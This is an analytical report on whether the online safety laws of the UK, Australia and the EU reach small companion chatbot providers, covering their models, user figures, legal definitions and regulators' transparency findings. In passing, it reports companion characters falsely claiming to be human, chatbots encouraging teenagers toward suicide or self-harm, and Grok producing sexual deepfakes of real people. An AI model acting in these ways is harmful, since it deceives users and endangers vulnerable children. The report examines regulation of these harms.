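# Can online safety laws written for social platforms govern small companion chatbot providers?

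## What companion chatbots are and how online safety laws work

A companion chatbot is an app or website that offers sustained conversation with an AI character presented as a friend, partner or confidant. Well-known examples include Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi, whose makers sell a relationship with the character. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini use similar technology, but their makers sell them as tools for finding information and getting work done.

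The UK, Australia and the European Union each have an online safety law that legislators drafted mainly for social platforms, where the danger comes from what people post to one another. These laws also seem the obvious way to regulate companion apps, but on those apps the user talks privately with a machine, and the company behind it may have fewer than ten employees.

### How a companion app works

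Every companion app is built around a language model, a program that produces a plausible continuation of a given text. When a user sends a message, the app combines a description of the character, notes about the user, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text, which it passes to the model. The model's continuation is the character's reply. The app repeats this process for each new message.

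Companion providers often get their models from somebody else. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, asked four providers which models they ran, and published the answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. At Nomi, 67% of the models were unmodified commercial ones, and another 17% were "community" models, which members of open platforms adapt and share for anyone to use. Chub AI ran only community models, though it had trained 56% of them further itself. Character.AI, the largest of the four, owned only a third of its models. These percentages count models, not conversations, so a single in-house model could handle most of a provider's conversations. In-house models may also depend on other companies. Nomi told the regulator that it did no initial training on its proprietary models, which suggests that it had adapted someone else's, and Chai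 left both the hosting and the safety mechanisms of one of its own models to an outside partner.

A general model becomes a particular companion through its system prompt, a standing set of instructions that sets the character's role, tone and limits. Users may write part of the prompt. Nomi's customers, for example, supply their companion's backstory, appearance, preferences and boundaries. The provider may add its own instructions, including safety rules, to the same text. Some time after September 2025, Nomi added a hidden instruction to every character's boundaries to refuse child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm.

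The character a companion chatbot plays can strongly affect its answers. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, describes asking several companions "are you human?" in November 2026. On the app Nastia, one character answered "not quite human" and another answered "fully flesh and blood". The evidence is a few screenshots rather than a survey, but on this one app, whether the user got a true answer depended on the character.

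A companion chatbot's model retains nothing from one exchange to the next, so the app saves the conversation, or a summary of it, and adds the relevant parts to the text it sends the model. This lets a companion ask about a user's sick dog three weeks after the user mentioned it. Providers also use old conversations for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all told eSafety that they fine-tuned models on their users' chat histories.

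Developers can filter a user's messages before they reach the model and the model's replies before they appear. A crude filter checks for banned words, while a better one uses a classifier, a program trained to judge whether a message concerns topics such as suicide or sexual content. At Chai, a flagged message goes to a different model trained to respond that the message was inappropriate. The app works without filters, so a hurried or indifferent developer can easily leave them out.

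Some apps also have a library of characters. UTS (2026) describes companions as working through characters that are either pre-made or made by users. On Chai, user-made characters can appear in a public feed where others can chat with them, while Nomi does not let users share theirs. In the UK, whether users can share characters can determine whether the main platform law applies.

### Three ways of being small

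A provider can run a companion service with very few people because it can rent or download the model and distribute the product through the app stores. Nomi told eSafety that it had seven staff. A companion service can still have a large audience. In January 2026, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, began investigating Novi, a companion company with nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) puts the whole English-language market at 68 million monthly and 16 million daily users.

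Revenue is a third measure, and it need not follow the other two. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in February 2025 and, later that year, annualised revenue of about $30 million, most of it from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That is roughly $1.50 a year for each monthly user. Messages from free users also use computing power, so a huge free audience can be a burden.

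On 12 October 2026 Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company's own announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), said that a sale was possible and that the platform would otherwise close. CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company had also faced lawsuits from families who alleged that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. These sources don't separate the cost of regulation from the company's other financial pressures. The case does show that the most popular companion app among Australian children could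 have a huge audience and still lack the money to keep operating.

Staff numbers determine whether anyone is available to write a risk assessment or answer a regulator's letter. Revenue affects what safety tools the company can buy and how much a fine hurts it. Of the three measures, audience size comes closest to measuring how much harm the service could do. In this report, "small provider" means a company with few staff or little revenue, however many users it has, so that the term covers the difficult case of a company with few resources and a large audience.

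### Who uses them

The most detailed recent figures on children come from Australia, where eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8% had ever used a companion app and 4% had done so in the past four weeks. The 8% is equivalent to around 200,000 children in the population. By comparison, 78% had ever used a general assistant, and eSafety gives 79% for children who had used either.

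The survey is limited because it recruited children through their parents from an online panel and relied on the children's own reports. Some children may have hidden their use of a companion, since only 43% of parents whose child had used one knew about it. The true figure could well be higher than 8%.

Half of the children who had used an assistant had done so for personal or social reasons, such as getting advice about their health or talking about their feelings. They made up about 39% of all the children surveyed, nearly five times the share who had ever opened a companion app. Children used the two products somewhat differently. Herbert and colleagues found that 46% of assistant users had sought personal advice from an assistant, while 28% of companion users had sought it from a companion. Social uses, such as role play, flirting or talking about interests, were more common among companion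 users (43%) than assistant users (28%). The companion percentages are rough because they are based on only 77 children.

British figures show a similar pattern. Ofcom published research on 24 November 2026 under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, and 9% of child users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the same 81% for internet users aged 8 to 17, so the two accounts disagree about the age group. Neither account limits the 9% to companion apps, so it includes children who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for company.

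Estimates of companion use can vary widely with the definition of a companion. Muldoon and Mullally report that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK have interacted with an "AI companion", ten times the Australian figure of 8% for children. Age alone can hardly explain a gap that large, and a broader definition of a companion probably accounts for much of it. In the US, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65% of 9- to 17-year-olds use AI in their free time, but it counts chatbots and companions together.

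Even a perfect law for small companion providers would therefore not affect most of children's personal conversations with AI, because those take place on the products of very large companies. The small providers still deserve attention because children with mental health conditions seem more likely to use companion apps. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7% of children without any disability or diagnosis.

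### How platform safety laws work

Modern platform laws make each service responsible for running itself safely, since no regulator can read everything that people post online. The company must assess which harms its service is likely to cause or spread, and how severe they would be, then take measures to reduce them. Codes of practice describe good measures. A regulator can demand information, investigate and impose or seek penalties, and in serious cases there may be a way to cut the service off. The UK, Australia and the EU all use these elements, though they apply them to different companies.

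In the UK, Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers search services and user-to-user services with links to the UK (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). A user-to-user service is one on which a user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. Services in scope must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also protect them from material such as encouragement of self-harm. Services that publish pornography must use "highly effective" age checks. The Act does not exempt services from these duties for being small, although Ofcom's codes are more demanding for services with over 7 million monthly UK users. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue (Hashim, *UK to Regulate AI Chatbots Under Online Safety Act*, 2026) or £18 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Character.AI's 2025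 revenue, the maximum would be £18 million, which is most of a year's revenue. Some chatbots fall outside the Act (Ofcom, *AI chatbots and online regulation*), but two statutes of April 2026 gave ministers powers that they are likely to use to tighten the rules on chatbots, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

eSafety enforces Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. Under the Act, the government sets Basic Online Safety Expectations, which describe the steps services should take to keep people safe. Failing to meet them is not in itself an offence, but eSafety can issue a transparency notice, which requires a provider to report how it meets them. The system also includes enforceable codes and standards on unlawful and age-restricted material. These expressly cover companion apps and other generative AI services, and most of the age-restricted codes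 took effect on 9 March 2026, just after the children's survey ended. The obligations depend on a service's risk. The highest-risk features need age assurance, which means verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age, while medium-risk services without age assurance need other protections for children. According to eSafety, courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

The EU's law is the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022. Any service that stores content for its users must give people a way to report illegal material. Online platforms, which also spread that content to the public, have further duties, including one to protect minors. A platform is exempt from most of these further duties if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the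 EU must formally assess risks to society. The European Commission supervises these large services, and national regulators supervise most others. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Because the exemption is based on staff and finances rather than audience, a seven-person companion company with a few million European users would be exempt from most of the further platform duties, and it would have too few users to face the heaviest ones.

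### What it means to govern effectively

Four tests determine whether a law governs a small companion provider effectively, and a law can pass some while failing others. First, the law has to cover the service. A definition that depends on users sharing content with each other can miss an app whose millions of users each talk only to a chatbot.

The duties also have to address the harms that companions cause. Rules about illegal or harmful content are better suited to a chatbot that gives a teenager instructions for suicide than to a dependence that grows over months of individually harmless messages. Ofcom has begun to consider this problem in its discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), which looks at risks beyond the individual harmful message, according to Children of the Digital Age.

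The provider also has to be able to comply. A company of seven people can add a filter or write an honest account of its risks, but it may not be able to run a moderation team around the clock. If it can meet a duty only by leaving the country, the duty removes the service without making it safer for anyone who still uses it. Chub AI blocked access from Australia when eSafety raised the Basic Online Safety Expectations with it.

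Finally, the regulator has to be able to make an unwilling provider comply. Ofcom's chair told MPs that it has hired 450 people for online safety (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026), far more than a company like Nomi employs. But a larger staff helps little if the company has no office or assets the regulator can reach, ignores its letters, or would rather shut down and reopen under another name than pay a fine.

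## Which companion chatbots the laws cover

The Online Safety Act has no category for chatbots. It covers a companion app only if the app is a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornography. Ofcom said in December 2025 that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornographic content. A single feature that breaks one of these conditions can bring an app under the Act.

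The category also decides which rules the provider has to follow. Part 3 of the Act governs user-to-user and search services, which must assess their risks, deal with illegal content and protect children. Part 5 governs pornography and requires little besides age checks. Some of a chatbot's output may be unregulated even when the Act covers the app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Part 3 applies to AI output only when users share it with each other or encounter it through search results.

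### Sharing between users

An app counts as a user-to-user service if one user could encounter another's content. This applies even if the first user didn't mean to share the content and nobody else saw it, according to *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor. A companion app with a "publish" button is therefore a user-to-user service even if nobody uses the button.

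Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) applies this definition to features that companion apps often have. An app is user-to-user if several people can join the same conversation with a chatbot, or if users can share characters they create in a library for others to talk to. Ofcom wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users of one platform made "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

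On this test, Winston Taylor puts Replika outside the user-to-user category and compares it to a game in which players never meet each other. GirlfriendGPT, where users can share characters, falls inside the category. Services whose users can communicate only by posting comments or reviews on the provider's own content are exempt. An app with a comment section under each of its staff-written characters would be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it let a customer publish a character.

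It is less clear whether the Act covers a private conversation with a character from the library. In its letter, Ofcom treats everything a user-made chatbot produces as user-generated content, which Part 3 regulates. Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, doubts this in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026), because the Act defines user-generated content as content that another user may encounter, and a reply in a one-to-one chat normally stays in that chat.

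Ofcom's reading makes the most sense if the character's creator counts as the person who generates the replies. The Act covers content that a user generates with an automated tool, and the person chatting would then be the "other user" who encounters it. But the creator never sees the conversation and may have written only a few lines of backstory, while the provider's model and the other person's messages shape every reply. If Rei-Anderson is right, the provider of a character library must police names, pictures and descriptions, but Part 3 does not cover the conversations, where most of the danger lies. This dispute does not arise for characters the provider wrote because, as Winston Taylor notes, output from accounts the provider controls is not user-generated content. The provider of an app with both kinds of character could therefore owe different duties for two nearly identical conversations.

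### Searching the web

Under section 229 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a search engine is anything that lets a person search more than one website or database. A companion chatbot that only checks its saved notes about the user seems to be searching a single database, which does not count. One that looks up news or medical advice seems much more like a search service. Ofcom's letter gives the example of a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums.

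Small providers will often buy their search function from a larger company, which makes it harder to tell whether the Act treats search as part of their service. A search engine does not count as part of a service if the person who controls it does not control the rest of the service. Winston Taylor finds no settled answer to whether AI services control the search function or are just customers of another company's search engine. The test under the Act is who controls the operations that let users make search requests and that generate the responses. A companion developer has some control over both, because its app determines when a search runs and its model generates the answer, but the index of websites belongs to another company.

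Rei-Anderson raises a further doubt, because the Act defines search results as content presented in response to a search request "made by the user". A user who mentions a sore knee and gets advice that the companion looked up without saying so has not obviously made a search request. Even if they have, Rei-Anderson thinks the duties cover only what the search found, not the rest of the conversation. Winston Taylor reads the definition more broadly, because it does not limit search results to copies of other people's pages.

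### Explicit images and explicit text

Unlike those rules, the pornography rules don't depend on sharing. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornographic content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see it and only for a moment. This includes explicit images that an app makes in a private chat. The app's provider must use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally encounter the images, and must keep a written record of how the checks work and how it considered users' privacy. According to Wiggin's *Online chatbots*, Ofcom is investigating Novi over the age-check duty.

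Ofcom's December 2025 explainer leaves some doubt about whether companion chatbots that produce only explicit text are regulated. Its list of regulated services mentions pornographic "images, video or audio", but it excludes a chatbot only if it "cannot generate pornographic content" of any kind. Under the second wording, an app that writes erotica would be regulated.

The narrower wording is correct because section 79 of the Act excludes pornographic content that consists only of text, or of text accompanied by emojis, symbols or a GIF that is not itself pornographic. The provider of a companion that sends only text, however explicit, does not have to check users' ages under Part 5. If the companion also has no sharing features and no web search, the Act does not cover it. The Act makes a similar exception for text in its list of the content most harmful to children, so even a user-to-user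 companion would not have to treat written erotica as it must treat explicit pictures.

Companions mainly produce text, so this is a large exception. It may be less sensible for companions than for a website of erotic stories, because a companion addresses the reader directly, remembers what they liked and asks what they would like next. A provider can also easily lose the exception, for example if its app reads the same explicit message aloud in the character's voice, because the content then no longer consists only of text. The exception mentions GIFs and emojis but not still photographs, so it's unclear how the Act treats an explicit message sent with an innocent portrait of the character.

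An app must also have links with the UK. For Part 5, this means that it has a significant number of UK users or that the UK is one of its target markets. Under Part 3, a user-to-user or search service can also qualify if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Part 3 might therefore cover an obscure foreign app with a library of dangerous characters, even though an equally obscure app that makes explicit images for a few dozen British customers might fall outside the age-check duty in Part 5.

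### Four invented apps

The examples below apply the tests to four imaginary companion chatbots. Each has enough British users to satisfy the rules on UK links and has only the features in its description.

| App | Does the Act cover it? | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A private text companion that draws its replies only from its model | No, even if the text is explicit | No duties under the Act |
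| A text companion with a public library of user-made characters | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Part 3 duties on risk, illegal content and child safety, with a dispute over whether they extend to private replies |
| A private companion that searches the live web | Probably, as a search service, though less clearly if another company controls the search engine | Part 3 duties for search services, centred on what the search returns |
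| A private companion that makes explicit images | Yes, as a publisher of pornography | Part 5 age checks and a written record, but no risk assessment |

A developer could turn the first app into any of the others in an afternoon, and back again just as quickly. These changes may have little to do with how dangerous the app is. If the second app closed its library but kept its characters the same, someone who had talked to one of them for months might notice no difference, but the provider would no longer owe any duties under the Act. A provider that gave its companion web search so that it could find a local crisis service might take on a full set of search duties. The rules give a small company that wants to avoid paperwork a reason to keep its users in private conversations cut off from other users and the web.

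None of these answers depends on the company's size. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites the government's estimate that the Act would cover 25,000 UK providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. The Act also covers volunteer-run forums.

### Why Ofcom investigated X and not the standalone Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it through an account on the social network X or through a separate service. In early January 2026, there were reports that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

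X is plainly a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could ask whether the company had assessed the risk of such images spreading on its platform, reduced that risk and taken the images down quickly. Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the standalone Grok service, because an image that a chatbot creates without searching the internet is generally in scope only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot. The Act's main duties would therefore apply only on X, even if the same model produced the same picture in both places.

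CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a law firm's summary, goes too far in putting the standalone Grok entirely outside the Act, because Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI under the pornography rules. Those rules, however, cover only children's access to the material, so a service could check every user's age perfectly and still make illegal images of real people for adults.

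Ofcom has since set aside the child-safety part of its case against X. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), it did so after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography. The part about illegal content was still open in mid-October, nine months after the investigation began.

A private text companion is in a similar position to the standalone Grok, except that the pornography rules do not cover it. If it encourages a user to commit suicide, the Act places no duty on the provider that Ofcom could enforce, although encouraging suicide is a crime.

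### The power to bring in more chatbots

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, gives the government a power to close this gap. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. It lets the Secretary of State change almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations, but only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are the crimes treated most strictly under the Online Safety Act, including child sexual abuse and terrorism offences.

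The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, whatever share of its content comes from AI. That definition would include every companion chatbot, as well as a furniture shop's website that has an AI assistant. Ministers can require these services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to report child sexual abuse material. They can give Ofcom the same powers to demand information and impose fines that it has over social platforms. They can also apply the rules to services based abroad, using the same test of UK links that applies to user-to-user and search services.

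They can also make exemptions. In the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and two other departments explained that regulations might exempt some types of AI service, or set thresholds that a service must meet before the duties apply, to keep the rules "targeted and proportionate". A threshold based on revenue or staff could exempt a companion provider with a handful of employees and millions of users, while one based on risk could keep it covered.

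The government is consulting from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027 on how to use the power. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the UK's culture and digital department, says regulations will follow later in 2027. Both Houses of Parliament will have to approve them. The government is asking which services to cover and what to require of them, and its questions extend to image, video and audio generators and to AI tools that act on a user's behalf. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), ministers have already decided to close the gap and want views only on how to do it. They propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. Ministers must also give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless they publish draft regulations first, which is unlikely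 because the consultation will still be open.

Regulations like these would require the provider of the private text companion in the table to consider, probably for the first time under UK online safety law, whether the character might encourage suicide, help with fraud or produce child sexual abuse material, and to act on any risks it found. Ofcom could fine a provider that did not comply.

### What would remain uncovered

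The new power covers only illegal content and the use of AI services for crime. Section 216A lists the duties that ministers may extend to AI services. The list includes the risk assessment and safety duties for illegal content, but not the separate duties to assess risks to children and to protect them from harmful but legal material. Ministers could even relabel AI services as user-to-user services, but only for purposes connected with illegal content and priority offences, so they probably could not use that route to impose the full set of child-safety duties.

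If a private text companion encouraged a 14-year-old to commit suicide, the new rules should apply. They probably would not apply if it praised the child for skipping meals, because encouraging an eating disorder is on the Act's list of content most harmful to children but is not generally a crime. They also would not apply if it begged the child not to log off, because no content category describes that. The exception for explicit text would presumably remain.

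The Act's definition of harm is broader than its duties. It covers psychological harm, including harm that accumulates from repeatedly encountering the same kind of content, which could plausibly describe a growing dependence on a companion chatbot. Section 216A forbids ministers to change this definition. They can use the power only against harm that arises from illegal content or priority offences, so the broad definition does not let them act when every message is lawful.

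Other laws might protect children. A separate statute of April 2026 on children's wellbeing and schools gives ministers powers over online services. The government is also preparing to ban under-16s from social media, but that ban may also miss private companions because they are not user-to-user platforms. Smith quotes a minister who said that the ban would apply to user-to-user platforms that exist for online interaction, let people post material and have an algorithm.

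### Does the Act suit chatbots?

The main argument for extending the Act is consistency. Hanson and Levitt (2026) told fellow peers in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act has an "uneven application" to generative AI. Similarly dangerous chatbots can have quite different obligations, as the four invented apps show. DCMS adds that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to see. If providers had to assess risks in advance and Ofcom could demand the evidence, the regulator would have some view of what happens in those conversations. Extending the Act would also be quick for legislation, because Ofcom already has the staff, the procedures and the power to fine.

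Rei-Anderson thinks the problem is structural, not just a loophole, because the Act assumes that the danger comes from content spreading. A user-to-user service must consider in its risk assessment "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated", but content from a private companion reaches only one person. The duty to take illegal material down swiftly is also of little use when the only person who will ever see the message has already read it. Winston Taylor similarly considers the takedown and complaints systems that Ofcom recommends "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots.

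The definition of illegal content raises a further difficulty because many crimes require intent, so a provider has to consider the state of mind behind content when judging whether it amounts to an offence. Winston Taylor asks whether a chatbot can have the necessary state of mind, or whether the law can attribute one to its provider or user. The Act makes clear that a bot's output can amount to an offence, but does not specify whose intent would count. If no one has the intent, a message urging self-harm might not count as illegal content, in which case a duty to deal with illegal content would not apply to it.

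Ministers seem to have anticipated some of this. Section 216A lets them rewrite the Act's provisions on bots and impose duties "similar" to the existing ones. The government's memorandum accepts that chatbots work differently from social platforms and need more tailored duties. Rei-Anderson wrote a few days before the memorandum came out, and the objection about dissemination is strongest against simply extending the existing duties. Regulations could, for example, require providers to test how their models respond to a suicidal user, without mentioning how far content spreads.

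Other objections are harder to resolve through better drafting. A power limited to illegal content cannot address the harm chatbots can do without producing anything illegal. Rei-Anderson also worries that providers might comply by monitoring private conversations, and that a broad rule could burden sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts vast numbers of downloadable AI models and could hardly assess each one. Rei-Anderson would instead use privacy law, under which the UK's data protection regulator was already investigating both X and xAI.

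Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to using such wide-ranging powers to change the law. Parliament will be able to approve or reject the regulations made under them, but not amend them line by line as it could a bill. The government argues that it doesn't yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into a statute and that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long.

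Smith criticises the Act as a whole, which he has long argued has "defectively designed foundations", and deliberately leaves the AI plans aside. He argues that rules written with large social media companies in mind will fit badly on the small services that make up most of those in scope. Chatbot rules could have the same problem if ministers write them for ChatGPT and then apply them unchanged to a company of seven people. For illegal content, the case for extending the Act still seems stronger than the case against, because the present boundary depends on features that have little to do with risk. The case for extension is much weaker for harms specific to companion chatbots.

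### The European Union

The Digital Services Act's coverage also depends on sharing, and is in some ways narrower than the UK law's. Article 3 defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people, at a user's request. A private text companion does not meet this definition because it disseminates nothing to the public. An app with an open library of user-made characters does, unless the library is only a minor and ancillary feature. If an app lets a user invite three friends into a conversation with a character, it would be user-to-user in the UK but probably not an online platform in the EU, because the user has chosen a fixed group of people.

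Explicit images do not change the classification, since the Digital Services Act has no equivalent of the UK's separate rules for services that generate pornography. A private companion may still count as a "hosting service", because it stores messages and character descriptions that users provide. If so, it must offer a way to report illegal content. It is unclear how this duty would apply to replies from the provider's own model, because the definition of hosting covers information that users supply.

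A small company that does run an online platform is exempt from most of the duties specific to platforms if it stays within the limits on staff and finances. The exemption covers the duty to protect minors, which is probably the most relevant one for a companion with a character library. It does not cover the basic hosting duties, and even an exempt platform must tell regulators how many users it has if they ask. The limits are generally calculated for the whole corporate group, so a big company cannot qualify by putting its companion app in a tiny subsidiary. A company that outgrows the limits keeps the exemption for another twelve months, unless the Commission designates its service as a very large platform, in which case the exemption ends at once.

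The EU could act over Grok's images on X, as the UK did, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January 2026. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that EU law requires platforms such as X to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content. A companion company with seven staff and no public library would face neither that duty nor the ordinary platform duties, though other EU laws, including the AI Act, may still apply.

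### Australia

Australia's Online Safety Act avoids most of these problems because it has a catch-all category. Besides social media and messaging services, it covers "designated internet services", which broadly means any other service that lets people access material over the internet. A private companion chatbot fits that description even if it has no share button, search function or explicit images. All four of the invented apps would fall under the Act. Their features would affect their category and obligations, but closing its character library would not take an app outside the Act.

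The broad category already covered companion chatbots without lawmakers having to foresee them. Industry codes and standards could then name these chatbots explicitly and set obligations to match the risk. The UK's law began with a short list of regulated services, and the UK is now trying to reach a similar position by adding a category for AI services.

A broad legal category covers very small companies as well as large ones. In Australia, Nomi had to answer eSafety's transparency notice even though it had a staff of seven. In the UK, Ofcom could not have treated Nomi as a user-to-user service based on its characters, because customers cannot share them.

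## What four providers told the Australian regulator

eSafety sent its transparency notices to Nomi, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI on 16 October 2025, and published a summary of their answers in March 2026. Few other public sources give as much detail about how small companion providers handle safety.

### How a transparency notice works

Section 57 of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* requires a provider that receives a transparency notice to report how far it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations. A court can penalise a provider that fails to report, but the Expectations themselves are not binding. If a provider's answers show that it falls short of them, eSafety can publish a statement saying so but cannot fine it.

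eSafety can send a notice to any social media, messaging or designated internet service, including a private companion app, whatever its size. Before sending a notice, the Commissioner must consider complaints about the service over the previous year and any weaknesses in its safety practices or terms of use, among other things. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the regulator may also consider how many people the service reaches and whether children use it.

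The notice comes with a template, and the provider has at least 28 days to fill it in. It must answer truthfully, even if the answer is commercially confidential or might incriminate it. But it only has to answer as far as it can, which helps a small company that has never collected the figures eSafety wants. The questions must also relate to the Expectations, as a tribunal found in a case eSafety lists among its legal proceedings.

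When eSafety announced the four notices, it warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The Act sets the maximum at 500 penalty units, or 2,500 for a company, so eSafety based its figure on a unit of A$330.

X Corp, the only provider known to have fought a notice all the way to a penalty, paid much less than the daily figure suggests. In February 2023, eSafety asked Twitter what it was doing about child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp the following month, and X Corp disputed that it had to answer a notice addressed to Twitter. It lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. In the penalty case that followed, Justice Wheelahan recorded X Corp's admission that it had not answered in the required way. Particle News' *X admits breach of Australian online safety law and is fined A$650,000* reports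 that the penalty covered about 38 days of non-compliance and calls the amount close to the maximum. At A$825,000 a day, 38 days would come to more than A$31 million, so the court evidently did not multiply the maximum by the number of days.

A penalty of A$650,000 could still ruin a company with seven staff. The delay is a bigger problem for the regulator, because the case lasted from February 2023 to May 2026 and small companies can disappear much faster. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy four days short of a year after receiving its notice.

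A notice cannot order a provider to change anything, and it gives eSafety no access to the provider's systems. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called in November 2026 for stronger powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work. For now, eSafety relies mainly on publicity, since it can publish a summary of the answers. It can also use the answers to judge whether a provider is complying with the binding industry codes.

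### Whom eSafety asked, and about what

eSafety picked services that were popular with Australian children, although "popular" is relative. In its 2026 survey, 5% of children had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. In a sample of 1,950, 0.3% is about six children. eSafety said that its choice did not mean it was more worried about these four than about other services, and that others might be doing better or worse. The findings therefore cannot stand for the whole market, and in particular they may miss obscure apps that no regulator has noticed.

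The questions covered age checks, enforcement of the terms of service, staffing, AI models and their training data, safety testing, and how the providers handled users' messages and the models' replies. They focused on child sexual exploitation and abuse material, which in Australian law includes text and AI-generated images; pornography, including sexually explicit chats with children; and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

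Emotional dependence received much less attention. eSafety did ask whether the apps told users how long they had been chatting or suggested that they seek help elsewhere. Character.AI notified under-18s after an hour. eSafety found that the other three had not reported robust measures of this kind.

The answers cover the three months from 1 July to 30 September 2025. Section 56 of the Act requires a one-off report to cover at least six months, and eSafety does not explain the difference in its report. A provider might have used this discrepancy to challenge the notice. A three-month period also doesn't show whether a company was improving or getting worse.

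### Staff, models and user reports

The table gives the main figures. Percentages are shares of each company's models, and some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Company's own models | 33% | 44% | 0% | 17% |
| Unmodified commercial models | 0% | 22% | 0% | 67% |
| Commercial models released already fine-tuned | 52% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
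| Community models | 15% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Confirmed reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No rule against it | 0 |
| Confirmed reports of child abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed reports of self-harm material | 642 | 28 | No specific rule | 2 |

Character.AI had 37 safety workers, including 16 moderators (11 of them contractors) and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. It had 20 million monthly users earlier in 2025, or roughly 540,000 for each safety worker. Chai's 6.5 safety workers included engineers who spent no more than 40% of their time on safety.

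Nomi told eSafety that none of its seven staff worked only on safety, though it said staff did spend time on it. This is plausible for a company that size, where everyone probably does several jobs, but it means that reading reports about suicidal users was nobody's main job.

eSafety points out that a provider using another company's model may not know what data the model was trained on. The provider can still filter what users type and what the model replies, so using an outside model is a poor excuse for having no filters. If anything, a provider that knows little about its model has more reason to check the output.

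The figures for user reports are much harder to interpret because they count reports from anywhere in the world that each provider confirmed as breaches of its own terms. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography and did not specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so it had no comparable breaches to count. All 47 of its child abuse reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, which are people or organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content. Character.AI's much higher numbers partly reflect its much larger audience, and might also reflect stricter rules or a report button that is easier to find.

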